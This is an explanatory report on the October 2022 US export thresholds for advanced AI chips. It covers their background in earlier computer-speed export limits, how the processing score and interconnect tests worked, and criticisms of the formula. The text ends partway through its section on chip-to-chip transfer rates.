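# The 2022 US chip export thresholds and their relation to later compute thresholds for AI

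## What the October 2022 rule did and why it singled out chips

The October 2022 rule restricted exports to China of the most powerful computer chips used for artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, released it on October 7, 2022. The rule covered a chip only if it had both a processing figure of at least 4800 (the chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on) and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia and other companies developed chips that complied with these limits. BIS then replaced the limits in October 2023.

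Governments have since written other laws that use computing thresholds. Some apply to anyone who trains an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and these appear to derive from the chip rule. Whether they do depends on what BIS meant the rule to achieve and how it worked.

### Licenses, graphics processors and clusters

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods leave the United States without one. BIS sets out which goods need one in the Export Administration Regulations, mainly in an appendix called the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list describes a type of item, often by technical measurements, and has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). It also gives one or more reasons for control, such as regional stability or anti-terrorism, which determine which destinations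 require a license. Other license requirements depend on who the buyer is or how the buyer intends to use the item, regardless of what the list says.

The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw images, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network requires similar arithmetic. The computer multiplies large tables of numbers, adjusts the model's internal values slightly, and repeats. A GPU does this far faster than a general-purpose processor because it has thousands of small arithmetic units rather than a few powerful ones.

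One GPU is not nearly enough to train a large model. Suppose a training run takes 3 × 10^23 operations and a chip continuously performs 300 trillion (3 × 10^14) per second. The run would take 10^9 seconds, or nearly 32 years. A thousand such chips sharing the work perfectly would finish in under 12 days. In practice they would take longer, because they have to exchange intermediate results at every step and lose computing time when they wait for data. Large models also don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers have to split each model across several chips.

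Developers therefore link hundreds or thousands of GPUs into a cluster, where the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of the chips. Nvidia (2023), the largest maker of these GPUs, described its business to shareholders as a combination of chips, systems, networking and software libraries.

### The letters of August 2022

On August 26, 2022, six weeks before the rule, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. The A100 was the company's current GPU for data centers, and the H100 was the successor it was about to release. Nvidia described the terms in its report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, for the quarter ended July 31. The requirement also covered the A100X, any computer containing an A100 or H100, and the technology to support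 or develop these products. The officials said they were concerned that the chips might go to a military user or be used for a military purpose.

The license requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched "thresholds that are roughly equivalent to the A100" in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The August requirement therefore already contained the two-part test of the October rule, but it used a commercial product as the benchmark where the October rule used numbers.

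AMD, a smaller rival in AI chips, received a similar instruction. Reuters (2022) reported on August 31 that US officials had told AMD to stop exporting its MI250 chip to China, and that the company believed its MI100 was unaffected. In its quarterly report of November 2, AMD confirmed that it could not ship the MI250 or the related MI250X to China or Russia without a license. AMD did not mention a performance benchmark in its account, but we know from Nvidia that the A100 was the benchmark.

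BIS apparently used an "is informed" letter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) explained that BIS may write to a single company and require a license for certain exports, on the ground that they carry an unacceptable risk of military use in one of a handful of countries, including China and Russia. BIS rarely does so. Such a letter works quickly and need not be published, but it binds only the company that receives it. Computer manufacturers who built the same chips into servers received none, as one of them evidently complained when BIS invited questions that October. In reply, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration at BIS, would not say whether the agency had issued any letters when she gave a public briefing on October 13 (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022).

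Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in sales were at risk for the quarter. It had projected revenue of $5.9 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2022). The government eased some of the side effects almost immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that by September 1 Nvidia had permission to make the exports it needed to finish developing the H100, to support American A100 customers until March 2023, and to handle orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) made clear that none of this allowed sales to Chinese customers. Nvidia said in the same quarterly report that it would try to meet those customers' needs with products the requirement did not cover.

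### The rule of October 7

The October rule turned instructions to individual companies into a regulation for everyone. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The agency accepted comments until December 12 but cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions as its reason for not taking them first (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The chip controls began on October 21. Other parts of the rule, in force from October 7 and October 12, restricted exports of equipment for making advanced chips in China and the help that Americans could give to Chinese chip factories.

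BIS added two main entries to the control list, ECCN 3A090 for the chips and ECCN 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. A chip classified elsewhere on the list, for instance because of its encryption functions, also needed a license if it met the same thresholds. BIS added another entry for lower-level computing chips but controlled these only for anti-terrorism reasons, which concern countries such as Iran and North Korea, so China could generally keep buying them.

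For chips above the threshold, the new license requirement covered exports to China, re-exports from other countries to China, and transfers within China. The rule treated Hong Kong as part of China, but Kendler said Macau kept separate requirements. The August letters had included Russia, but the new regional stability control did not. This probably made little difference. Kendler said of the equipment entries that any new entry on the list triggers the license requirements already in force for Russia, and the same should be true of chips. The United States acted alone, though Kendler said BIS would seek other countries' agreement to the new entries.

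The license requirement came close to a ban because BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a reason to do otherwise. The rule's text makes an exception only for chipmaking items bound for companies in China that are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, which get case-by-case review. Kendler described the exception more broadly, as applying to American and allied companies' facilities under all the new controls. For everyone else, she said, officials would weigh the item's non-commercial uses, the risk of diversion to the military, and whether the buyer could get something similar elsewhere. BIS expected the new chip and computer entries to bring in 1,600 additional applications a year.

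The rule did not require the return of equipment already sold. BIS allowed repairs and software updates for equipment that had reached China lawfully, so a Chinese company with a cluster of A100s could keep it running unless the cluster was large enough to fall under a separate control on supercomputers.

Chips made abroad were a harder problem. Other companies manufacture Nvidia's and AMD's chips, largely in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving the United States could miss a chip shipped directly from an Asian factory to a Chinese buyer. BIS therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. The October rule covered a foreign-made chip if it reached the 3A090 thresholds and the seller knew that it was going to China or into a product that was. The chip also had to be the direct product of specified American software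 or technology, or come from a factory that was itself such a product or had a major component that was.

The same mechanism also restricted Chinese chip designers. If a company headquartered in China used American software to design a chip above the threshold and wanted a factory abroad to make it, sending the design out of China and shipping the finished chips back would both require a US license. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this by pointing to a history of Chinese-designed chips ending up in military programs. The threshold therefore limited what any company could supply to China using American tools, wherever the factory was, so it mattered to far more companies than Nvidia and AMD.

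### Why chips

To justify the rule, BIS wrote that China's armed forces were using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate decisions, to plan and supply operations, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. It said Chinese institutions were using such computing to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. It also said the authorities were using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track citizens without regard for their rights. Kendler also cited disinformation campaigns.

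BIS supported its claims about supercomputers with its own earlier findings, such as a 2015 decision that China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors in two machines, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which officials believed were supporting nuclear weapons work. For AI, the background to the rule lists uses but cites no comparable case. The argument for restricting AI chips was based more on what they could make possible than on anything a Chinese laboratory was known to have done with an A100.

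BIS also had a reason not to simply forbid sales to the military. It already had such controls, but many applied only when the person involved knew that an export or a service would contribute to a forbidden use. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research and industry, makes forbidden uses much harder to recognize. It was writing about Americans working with Chinese chip factories, but the argument also applies fairly well to GPUs. If an exporter cannot tell whether a processor sold to an internet company will later serve the army, a rule about purposes gives little protection, and the obvious alternative is to control the processor itself.

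Kendler also said that AI capabilities depend on supercomputing, which in turn depends on advanced semiconductors. Chips are the easiest of these to regulate because they are physical objects with published specifications, come from few suppliers, and have to be shipped across borders, whereas a training method can be emailed. BIS did not make the argument in these terms, but the structure of the rule is consistent with it.

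Kendler, drawing on remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan the month before, said the government had to give up its earlier aim of keeping a "relative" advantage in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. It would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government that wants only to stay some distance ahead can raise its export limits from time to time, letting its rival buy better chips as its own improve. If it wants the largest possible lead, it has reason to keep the limit fixed so that the gap widens with each new generation of chips.

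In the same briefing, though, Kendler said that BIS had scoped the rule narrowly, so that it applied "only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today" and disrupted trade as little as possible. That aim conflicted with seeking the largest possible lead, which would have required a lower threshold covering more chips. By setting the threshold near the A100, BIS restricted the best chips on the market but still allowed sales of those just below them, at least for the time being. The agency seems not to have been entirely sure of this choice, since it asked the public whether a broader or different control on these chips was warranted.

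Because the rule mentions artificial intelligence repeatedly, one question submitted for the briefing asked what definition of AI BIS had used. Kendler answered that the controls rest on the technical parameters of the chip and are "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence". This was convenient for exporters, who could tell from a specification sheet whether a chip was above the threshold without asking what the customer would compute. But it also meant that a chip above the threshold needed a license whether the buyer planned to train a language model or forecast the weather. McGregor (2022) had raised that concern about the August letters in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, warning that they might hold back technical progress in fields far from the military.

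## Earlier export limits based on computer speed

By 2022, US officials had been licensing computer exports based on speed since the 1980s, whatever the buyer planned to do with the machines. They had raised the limit every few years as ordinary computers got faster. This suited the government's aim of staying only some distance ahead, which Kendler said it now had to give up.

The first controls were informal. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes a plan that the United States and Japan negotiated in 1984 to restrict sales of supercomputers to other countries. It worked for a few years because the machines were huge, rare and hard to run without the maker's help. By the late 1980s other kinds of computer could reach similar speeds, and American manufacturers wanted a definition that told them which sales needed approval. Congress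 supplied one in a 1988 trade law: 160 million floating-point operations per second. (A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part.)

### MTOPS and the rising limit

In 1991 the Commerce Department adopted a broader measure, composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated each processor's peak rate of operations, including operations on short numbers, and combined the results into one rating for the whole computer. The rating described raw capacity, and officials, manufacturers and academics who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from it by a factor of two.

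In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could send any computer to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and almost nothing to the fourth, which included Iran and Libya. China and Russia were in the third tier, along with India, Israel and dozens of others. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined how the administration had chosen its speed limits. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already "uncontrollable" and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The study used "uncontrollable" to mean that tracking such machines would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. GAO found no empirical evidence supporting the study's conclusion.

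The table gives the main limits for China and Russia. The two earliest figures define a supercomputer, and the rest are levels above which exporters needed a license.

| Date | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Until late 1993 | 195 MTOPS | Johnston |
| Late 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | Johnston |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 2,000 for buyers of military or weapons concern | GAO, 1998 |
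| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | GAO, 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) |

The limit rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of 974, which agrees with GAO's 2002 description of a nearly thousandfold rise since 1993. The last MTOPS increase came in two legal steps. In January 2002 the government created a license exception that let exporters ship computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to the third tier without applying for a license. The control level stayed at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

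The administration based these limits on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 it expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so it set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. Desktop computers soon exceeded the older limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, put most new desktops of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many would have needed a license for China under the 1996 rules.

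Some of the forecasts were wrong. The 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on a forecast that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies that May, only Unisys was making one. Defense officials told the auditors that the level was chosen based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Yet computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

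The government usually approved exports even above the limit. In 2001, the Commerce Department received 16 applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for sales to China. The presumption of denial in the October 2022 rule was a much harsher policy, regardless of where BIS set the threshold.

Congress was more suspicious than the administration. After the 1996 change, several unlicensed computers reached China and Russia, including 17 that went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export law and paid an $8.5 million fine. In a November 1997 defense law, Congress required the president to justify each new limit by reporting on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found in 2000 that the reports justified the limits poorly. The report for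 August 2000 covered 22 military applications, while a study commissioned by the government listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS.

### The clustering objection

The limits applied to each machine separately, so a buyer who could not get a license for a supercomputer could instead buy unrestricted computers and link them into a cluster. The Stanford study had raised this possibility in 1995, and by 2000 it was GAO's main reason for calling the whole system ineffective. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had reported clusters of ordinary components that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure. Its analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security" and estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their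 cost.

A cluster performed worse than a supercomputer with the same rating. The Livermore analysts thought that commodity clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Some problems don't divide into parts that separate computers can work on at once, and some battlefield tasks need answers faster than a cluster can produce them. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO also warned against multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of machines, because this ignores the time they spend communicating. If the 70,000 figure was calculated this way, it was too high.

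The Commerce and Defense departments generally accepted GAO's account of clustering and of the flaws in MTOPS. They rejected its proposal for a panel of experts, saying that government agencies were already studying the matter. GAO asked for documents showing this but received none.

By 2002 the Commerce Department was quoting GAO's words from 2000 to argue for looser limits, reasoning that controls on single machines did less good once companies could link many small ones. The State Department went further, telling GAO that high performance computers "can no longer be controlled effectively" and noting that the American weapons laboratories were moving to clusters. Defense officials disagreed about whether countries of concern could already build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS. Two senior offices thought they could, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security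 Administration thought such countries still faced significant obstacles.

GAO's argument had also shifted. In 2000 it stressed that buyers could get around the limit by building clusters, and in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would save China and Russia from having to build them. The two points are compatible. A buyer who had to build a cluster lost some speed and had to do extra work, so the limit probably still had some effect, though much less than its numerical value would imply.

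One idea GAO collected in 2000 was to control the equipment that links computers together. Officials and manufacturers thought this was nearly impossible because factories worldwide made cheap switches and network cards. They thought controls might work only for high-end equipment, where the technology was proprietary and buyers depended on the vendor. The very fast chip-to-chip links that BIS included in its 2022 test seem to fit that description.

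### Weighted teraflops

In April 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. MTOPS had come to overrate cheap computers because ordinary microprocessors had gained multimedia instructions that performed many operations on short numbers. Counting these operations overstated a machine's scientific computing ability by as much as a factor of two. The government mainly wanted to restrict vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

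The change needed the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (40 at the time) that coordinates export controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. In 2002 the State Department had dismissed a similar measure as no better than MTOPS and unacceptable to the other members. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed the new formula, and the members accepted it unanimously.

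The formula adds up the processors in a computer:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate at which a processor adds and multiplies floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops). An exporter calculates R by multiplying the processor's clock frequency by the number of such operations the processor completes in each cycle. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. BIS based these weights on how the two types performed on representative programs, and called the lower one a rough approximation. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

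The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) uses a cluster of servers with AMD Opteron processors as an example. Each processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle, so R is 0.0052 teraflops. Because the Opteron is not a vector processor, R is multiplied by 0.3, and each processor contributes 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. Each server has four of these processors, so its rating is 0.00624 WT.

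The whole cluster also rates 0.00624 WT, however many servers it contains. BIS told exporters to count only the fastest machine when machines were joined by a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. It did require them to add up processors joined by a specially designed network. The Cray XT3 supercomputer used such a network to join Opterons of the same speed, and with 1,024 of them it rated about 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit of 0.75. The same 1,024 processors in Ethernet-linked servers would have rated 1/256 as much.

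BIS had in effect conceded the clustering objection when it acknowledged that Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers and set the limit accordingly. Since 1999 officials had also considered formulas that included the bandwidth of memory or of the links between processors. They rejected these because the terms were hard to define or because manufacturers would have had to reveal even more confidential data. The formula they chose required little beyond published specifications, and the same was true of the thresholds BIS set in 2022.

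### What remained in 2022, and what was new

The October 2022 rule contains some of the old limits because BIS reprinted several existing entries to add to them. One of these, ECCN 4A994.b, still covers digital computers with an adjusted peak performance of 0.0128 WT or more. A server with nine of the Opterons from the 2006 example would exceed that limit. The limit had already risen a long way by 2022. Before April 2006 it was 6 MTOPS, about the performance of an Intel 386, and BIS converted that figure to 0.00001 WT.

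ECCN 3A991.a.3 covers microprocessors with more than one external connection for linking them in parallel, at a transfer rate of 2.5 megabytes per second. The 600 gigabytes per second in the new chip entry is 240,000 times as much. A neighboring line covers any microprocessor with a clock frequency above 25 megahertz. BIS controlled these items only for anti-terrorism reasons, so the controls generally did not stop sales to China, which may be why the thresholds had not been updated. The 2.5-megabyte line shows that link speed between processors was a licensing criterion before anyone designed a chip for large language models.

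Weighted teraflops (WT) also remained in use for more serious controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security still restricted technology for developing or producing computers above 15 WT. The Wassenaar level for computer technology had been 0.04 WT in 2006.

None of these measures suited AI chips. Developers can train neural networks largely with short numbers, often 16 bits long, but adjusted peak performance counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. BIS stopped counting short-number arithmetic in 2006 because cheap, widely available processors could do it and counting it brought "no offsetting benefit to national security". A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but could not handle 64-bit ones would have scored zero on adjusted peak performance. Under the 2022 formula, the same chip scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly the processing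 threshold.

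## How the rule measured processing performance

The October 2022 rule gave each chip a processing score and set the threshold at 4800. An exporter multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the length in bits of the numbers in each operation, and added up the results for all the processing units on the chip:

score = TOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units

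The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two examples that just reach the threshold of 4800: 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. Kendler shortened the second to "300 TOPS at 16 bits" when she briefed the public. BIS had no name for the score in 2022 and began calling it total processing performance a year later. A chip that reached 4800 needed a license for China only if it also had fast links to other chips.

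### Why bit length is in the formula

Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. Calculations in 16 bits generally run faster than those in 32 bits, need less area on the chip and use half the memory, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia lists the A100's peak speed as 19.5 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at 64 bits, 312 at 16 bits and 624 at 8 bits.

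A limit of 300 TOPS that ignored bit length would have been easy to get around. Nvidia could have put the A100 far below the limit by rating it at 64 bits, while a cheap chip that worked only on 4-bit numbers might have exceeded it without being much use for training. Multiplying TOPS by bit length removes most of this problem. The A100 scores 4,992 at both 16 bits (312 × 16) and 8 bits (624 × 8).

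The adjustment can be very large. In 2024 Nvidia reported that the AI performance of its GPUs had grown a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 TOPS for the P100 to 20,000 for the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit numbers on the P100 with 4-bit numbers on the B200. The B200 figure also assumes that half the numbers are zeros and that the chip can skip them, a speedup the 2022 rule did not let exporters count. Without that speedup, the figure is about 10,000. Multiplying by bit length gives 19 × 16 = 304 for the P100 and about 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 for the B200, a roughly 130-fold increase.

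The weighting is still rough because halving the length of the numbers usually cuts the circuitry needed for a multiplication by more than half. A chip that handles only short numbers can therefore score higher with the same area of silicon.

### How exporters worked out a chip's speed

BIS attached five technical notes to the formula. It told exporters to use the highest speed theoretically possible, with every processing element running at once. For Nvidia's V100, an older GPU, this speed comes from its tensor cores, which are units that multiply small tables of numbers called matrices. Each tensor core of that generation multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third in every clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-accumulate steps. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and a top clock speed of 1.53 billion cycles per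 second:

640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion operations per second

Real programs never keep every core busy in every cycle, but the score assumes that they do.

Exporters also had to assume the highest speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Chipmakers already advertise the theoretical maximum, so a distributor who knew nothing about chip design could usually look it up. The requirement also meant that a company couldn't advertise one speed and report a lower one to the government.

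If a chip worked at several bit lengths, the exporter had to use whichever gave the highest score. The A100 scores the same at 8 and 16 bits, but AMD lists its MI250X at 383 TOPS for both, which gives scores of 3,064 at 8 bits and 6,128 at 16. If AMD had been free to choose, it could have used the 8-bit score, which is well under the threshold.

The remaining adjustment favored chipmakers, because BIS told exporters to use a chip's speed for "dense" matrices, without skipping any multiplications by zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some of these multiplications when at least two of every four neighboring values are zeros. This "sparse" mode doubles the advertised speed, to 624 TOPS at 16 bits for the A100, which would give it a score of 9,984. BIS's choice seems reasonable, because a model gets the extra speed only if its developers can set half its values to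 zero in the right pattern without making it worse.

The table applies these instructions to five chips, using the peak 16-bit speeds that Nvidia and AMD publish. The H100 comes in several versions, and SXM is the fast one that mounts directly on a server's circuit board.

| Chip | Released | Peak dense speed at 16 bits (TOPS) | Score | Share of 4800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 2,000 | 42% |
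| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 184.6 | 2,954 | 62% |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 104% |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 383 | 6,128 | 128% |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 2022 | 989 | 15,824 | 330% |

The threshold is 4 percent below the A100's score. It appears to be based on the A100's speed, rounded down to 300 TOPS, which fits that chip's role as the benchmark in August. As expected, AMD's restricted MI250X is also above the threshold, and its MI100 is below it.

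An A100 that ran 4 percent slower would have scored just under the 4800 threshold, whereas an H100 would have had to be about 70 percent slower. The threshold stayed fixed while chips improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a top chip that just reached the threshold would have a successor with four times its score in under three years.

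### Chips that are not GPUs

BIS wanted the formula to cover designs that hardly anyone was selling yet. The entry lists GPUs, Google-style tensor processing units, vision and text processors, programmable chips and chips designed for a single application. For scoring, it separates processors that execute machine instructions, such as GPUs, from "primitive computational units", BIS's term for circuits that take in one or more values and produce a result, with or without adjustable weights. BIS's examples include artificial neurons, multiply-accumulate units, and devices that compute with light or memristors (components whose electrical resistance stores a value).

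Some of these circuits are analog, so they represent a number by the strength of a signal and have no bit length. BIS assigned them a bit length of 8, so an analog chip reached the threshold at 600 TOPS. Exporters had to add the scores of different kinds of unit on the same chip, because otherwise a designer could have divided the work between two technologies and kept each one below the threshold. For example, a chip with 200 TOPS of ordinary 16-bit processing (3,200) and 200 TOPS of analog processing (1,600) would score 4,800, which is exactly the threshold.

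BIS also had to define an operation for circuits that do not run instructions. Under its definition, a unit performs 2N − 1 operations each time it updates an output based on N inputs. This matches the ordinary arithmetic count for a unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, which takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions.

However, BIS also said that every adjustable weight inside the unit counts as an input. Four signals and four weights then make eight inputs and 15 operations, about twice the arithmetic that the circuit performs. Similarly, a multiply-accumulate unit multiplies two numbers and adds a running total. If that total counts as an input, the unit counts as performing five operations per step instead of the usual two. If a company had built the V100's arithmetic into fixed circuits that executed no instructions, the chip would score 2,000 on the usual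 count, but 5,000 on this literal one, which would exceed the threshold.

Bit length was also ambiguous. BIS defined it as the longest bit length of any input or output of the operation. Tensor cores often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the total in 32 bits for accuracy, and a strict reader could call that a 32-bit operation. A chip would then reach 4800 at 150 TOPS, a speed the MI100 exceeds. Kendler's "300 TOPS at 16 bits" suggests that BIS did not intend that reading.

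### Complaints about the calculation

Companies noticed these problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule and answered them when it replaced the thresholds a year later. One commenter wrote that only a few experts in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the rule, and that other companies would unknowingly break it or refuse legal sales. Another pointed out that the speed calculation depends on the word "operations", which the bureau had not defined and which has no consistent meaning in the industry, and a third asked for a formula.

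Some objections concerned particular products. BIS had counted "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations, and a commenter observed that these terms could cover any data processing, including a network router's. BIS replied that it had not intended to cover telecommunications equipment. Another commenter asked how to rate programmable chips, which cannot calculate until someone configures them. BIS considered writing a practitioner's guide, like the one it wrote for adjusted peak performance in 2006, but decided to simplify the rule instead.

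The control list now contained both the new score and an older measure, weighted teraflops. BIS explained that the new score applies to a single chip, while weighted teraflops applies to the combined performance of many chips. A computer could exceed both limits, and the original rule had not made clear how to classify one that did.

A smaller flaw was that the chip entry covered scores of 4800 "or more", while the matching entry for computers covered only machines with a chip that "exceeds" the limit. Read literally, the entries could require a license for a chip scoring exactly 4800 when it was exported by itself but not when it was inside a server. BIS corrected the wording in 2023.

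The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the charge that only a handful of people could understand the rule, but it agreed that the speed calculation was ambiguous and that the notes were "not adequate for a consistent interpretation". Neither its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), posted three weeks after the rule, nor the updated *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), posted in January, explained how to count operations. Exporters had to rely on the original notes until November 2023, when a new definition took effect that counted each multiply-accumulate step as two operations.

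The ambiguity probably mattered little for the chips that most worried BIS, the A100 and H100, because their advertised 16-bit speeds already put them above 4800. It mattered more for unusual designs and for chips between about half the threshold and the threshold, where a different way of counting could change the result.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

A more serious criticism is that the score uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which chips rarely reach. BIS had practical reasons for this choice. A measured speed depends on the program, the supporting software and the engineers' skill, and a manufacturer that wanted a low result could easily produce one. The theoretical figure is the same for everyone, and an exporter can find it without owning the chip.

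A chip's actual speed can be far below its peak, usually because the chip is waiting for data from its memory. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 300 TOPS at 16 bits and can read 2,000 gigabytes per second from memory. It runs a language model with 10 billion parameters (the model's internal values), each taking up two bytes. To generate one token, a word or part of a word, for a single user, the chip has to read all 20 gigabytes of parameters, which it can do at most 100 times per second. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 20 billion operations, so the chip performs at most about 2 trillion operations per second, less than 1 percent of its peak. Because memory bandwidth is the limit, doubling it would double the number of tokens per second, while doubling the peak speed would have no effect.

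The chip gets much closer to its peak when it uses each parameter many times after reading it, as it does when serving many users at once or processing many pieces of text together in training. The score is therefore a better guide to how well a chip can train a model than to how fast it can run one for a few people.

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, found a similar pattern when they searched for chip designs that would comply with the export limits, including limits added after 2022. Their best designs processed a user's prompt 4 percent faster than a restricted chip and generated the response 27 percent faster. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so this stage depends mostly on arithmetic, which the rules limit. Generating the response depends more on memory, which leaves designers more room for improvement. They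 also found that theoretical speed alone is a poor predictor of performance. When they combined theoretical speed with limits on a chip's architecture, the range of performance among qualifying designs was up to 42.4 times narrower.

The 2022 formula did not include memory, which increasingly limits chip performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the size and bandwidth of the memory attached to Nvidia's data center GPUs doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At that rate, memory bandwidth does not quite triple in five years, while 16-bit speed grows about elevenfold. They criticize the later export limits for also leaving out memory.

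Software also affects how much AI training a chip with a given score can do. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that developers can sidestep limits on processing performance by using increasingly efficient training software, and cites a large model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on chips that complied with the rules. This is a good reason not to treat 4800, or any other chip specification, as a fixed level of AI capability, since people can write better software after buying the chip. It is a weaker argument against having a threshold, because developers with unrestricted chips can usually adopt the same software and keep their advantage.

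### The lower tier

BIS also created a much lower threshold, in ECCN 3A991.p, for chips not listed elsewhere that perform at least 8 TOPS or exchange data with other chips at 150 gigabytes per second or more. A chip needs to meet only one of these figures, whereas the main entry requires it to meet both of its thresholds. The 8 TOPS figure does not depend on bit length. A chip that performs 8 TOPS on 8-bit numbers would score 64 on the main formula, or 1/75 of the main threshold. The V100 performs more than fifteen times the 8 TOPS minimum.

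BIS repeated its instructions to use the theoretical maximum and the manufacturer's highest claim, but left out the ones about sparse matrices and choosing between bit lengths. An exporter presumably had to use the highest figure the manufacturer advertised. Few exporters would have had reason to dispute that requirement, because the entry did not restrict ordinary sales to China.

The older part of the same entry already covered microprocessors that performed 5 billion floating-point operations per second, 1/1,600 of the new figure of 8 TOPS. The addition probably mattered most for graphics and AI chips that exporters did not classify as microprocessors. The new threshold was low enough to affect consumer electronics. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security described the chips in this tier as "low-level" and added them to an existing license exception for consumer communications devices.

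## Why the rule also measured links between chips

A chip that scored 4800 or more needed a license for China only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Chips in a cluster lose computing time when they wait for each other's data, so fast links are a sign that a manufacturer designed a chip for clusters.

### What counted toward the 600 GB/s

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit on a chip's "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs". An exporter calculates this by adding up the transfer rates of every connection on the chip, whether it leads to another GPU, the server's main processor or a network card. Data going out and data coming in both count, so a link that carries 25 GB/s each way counts as 50 GB/s.

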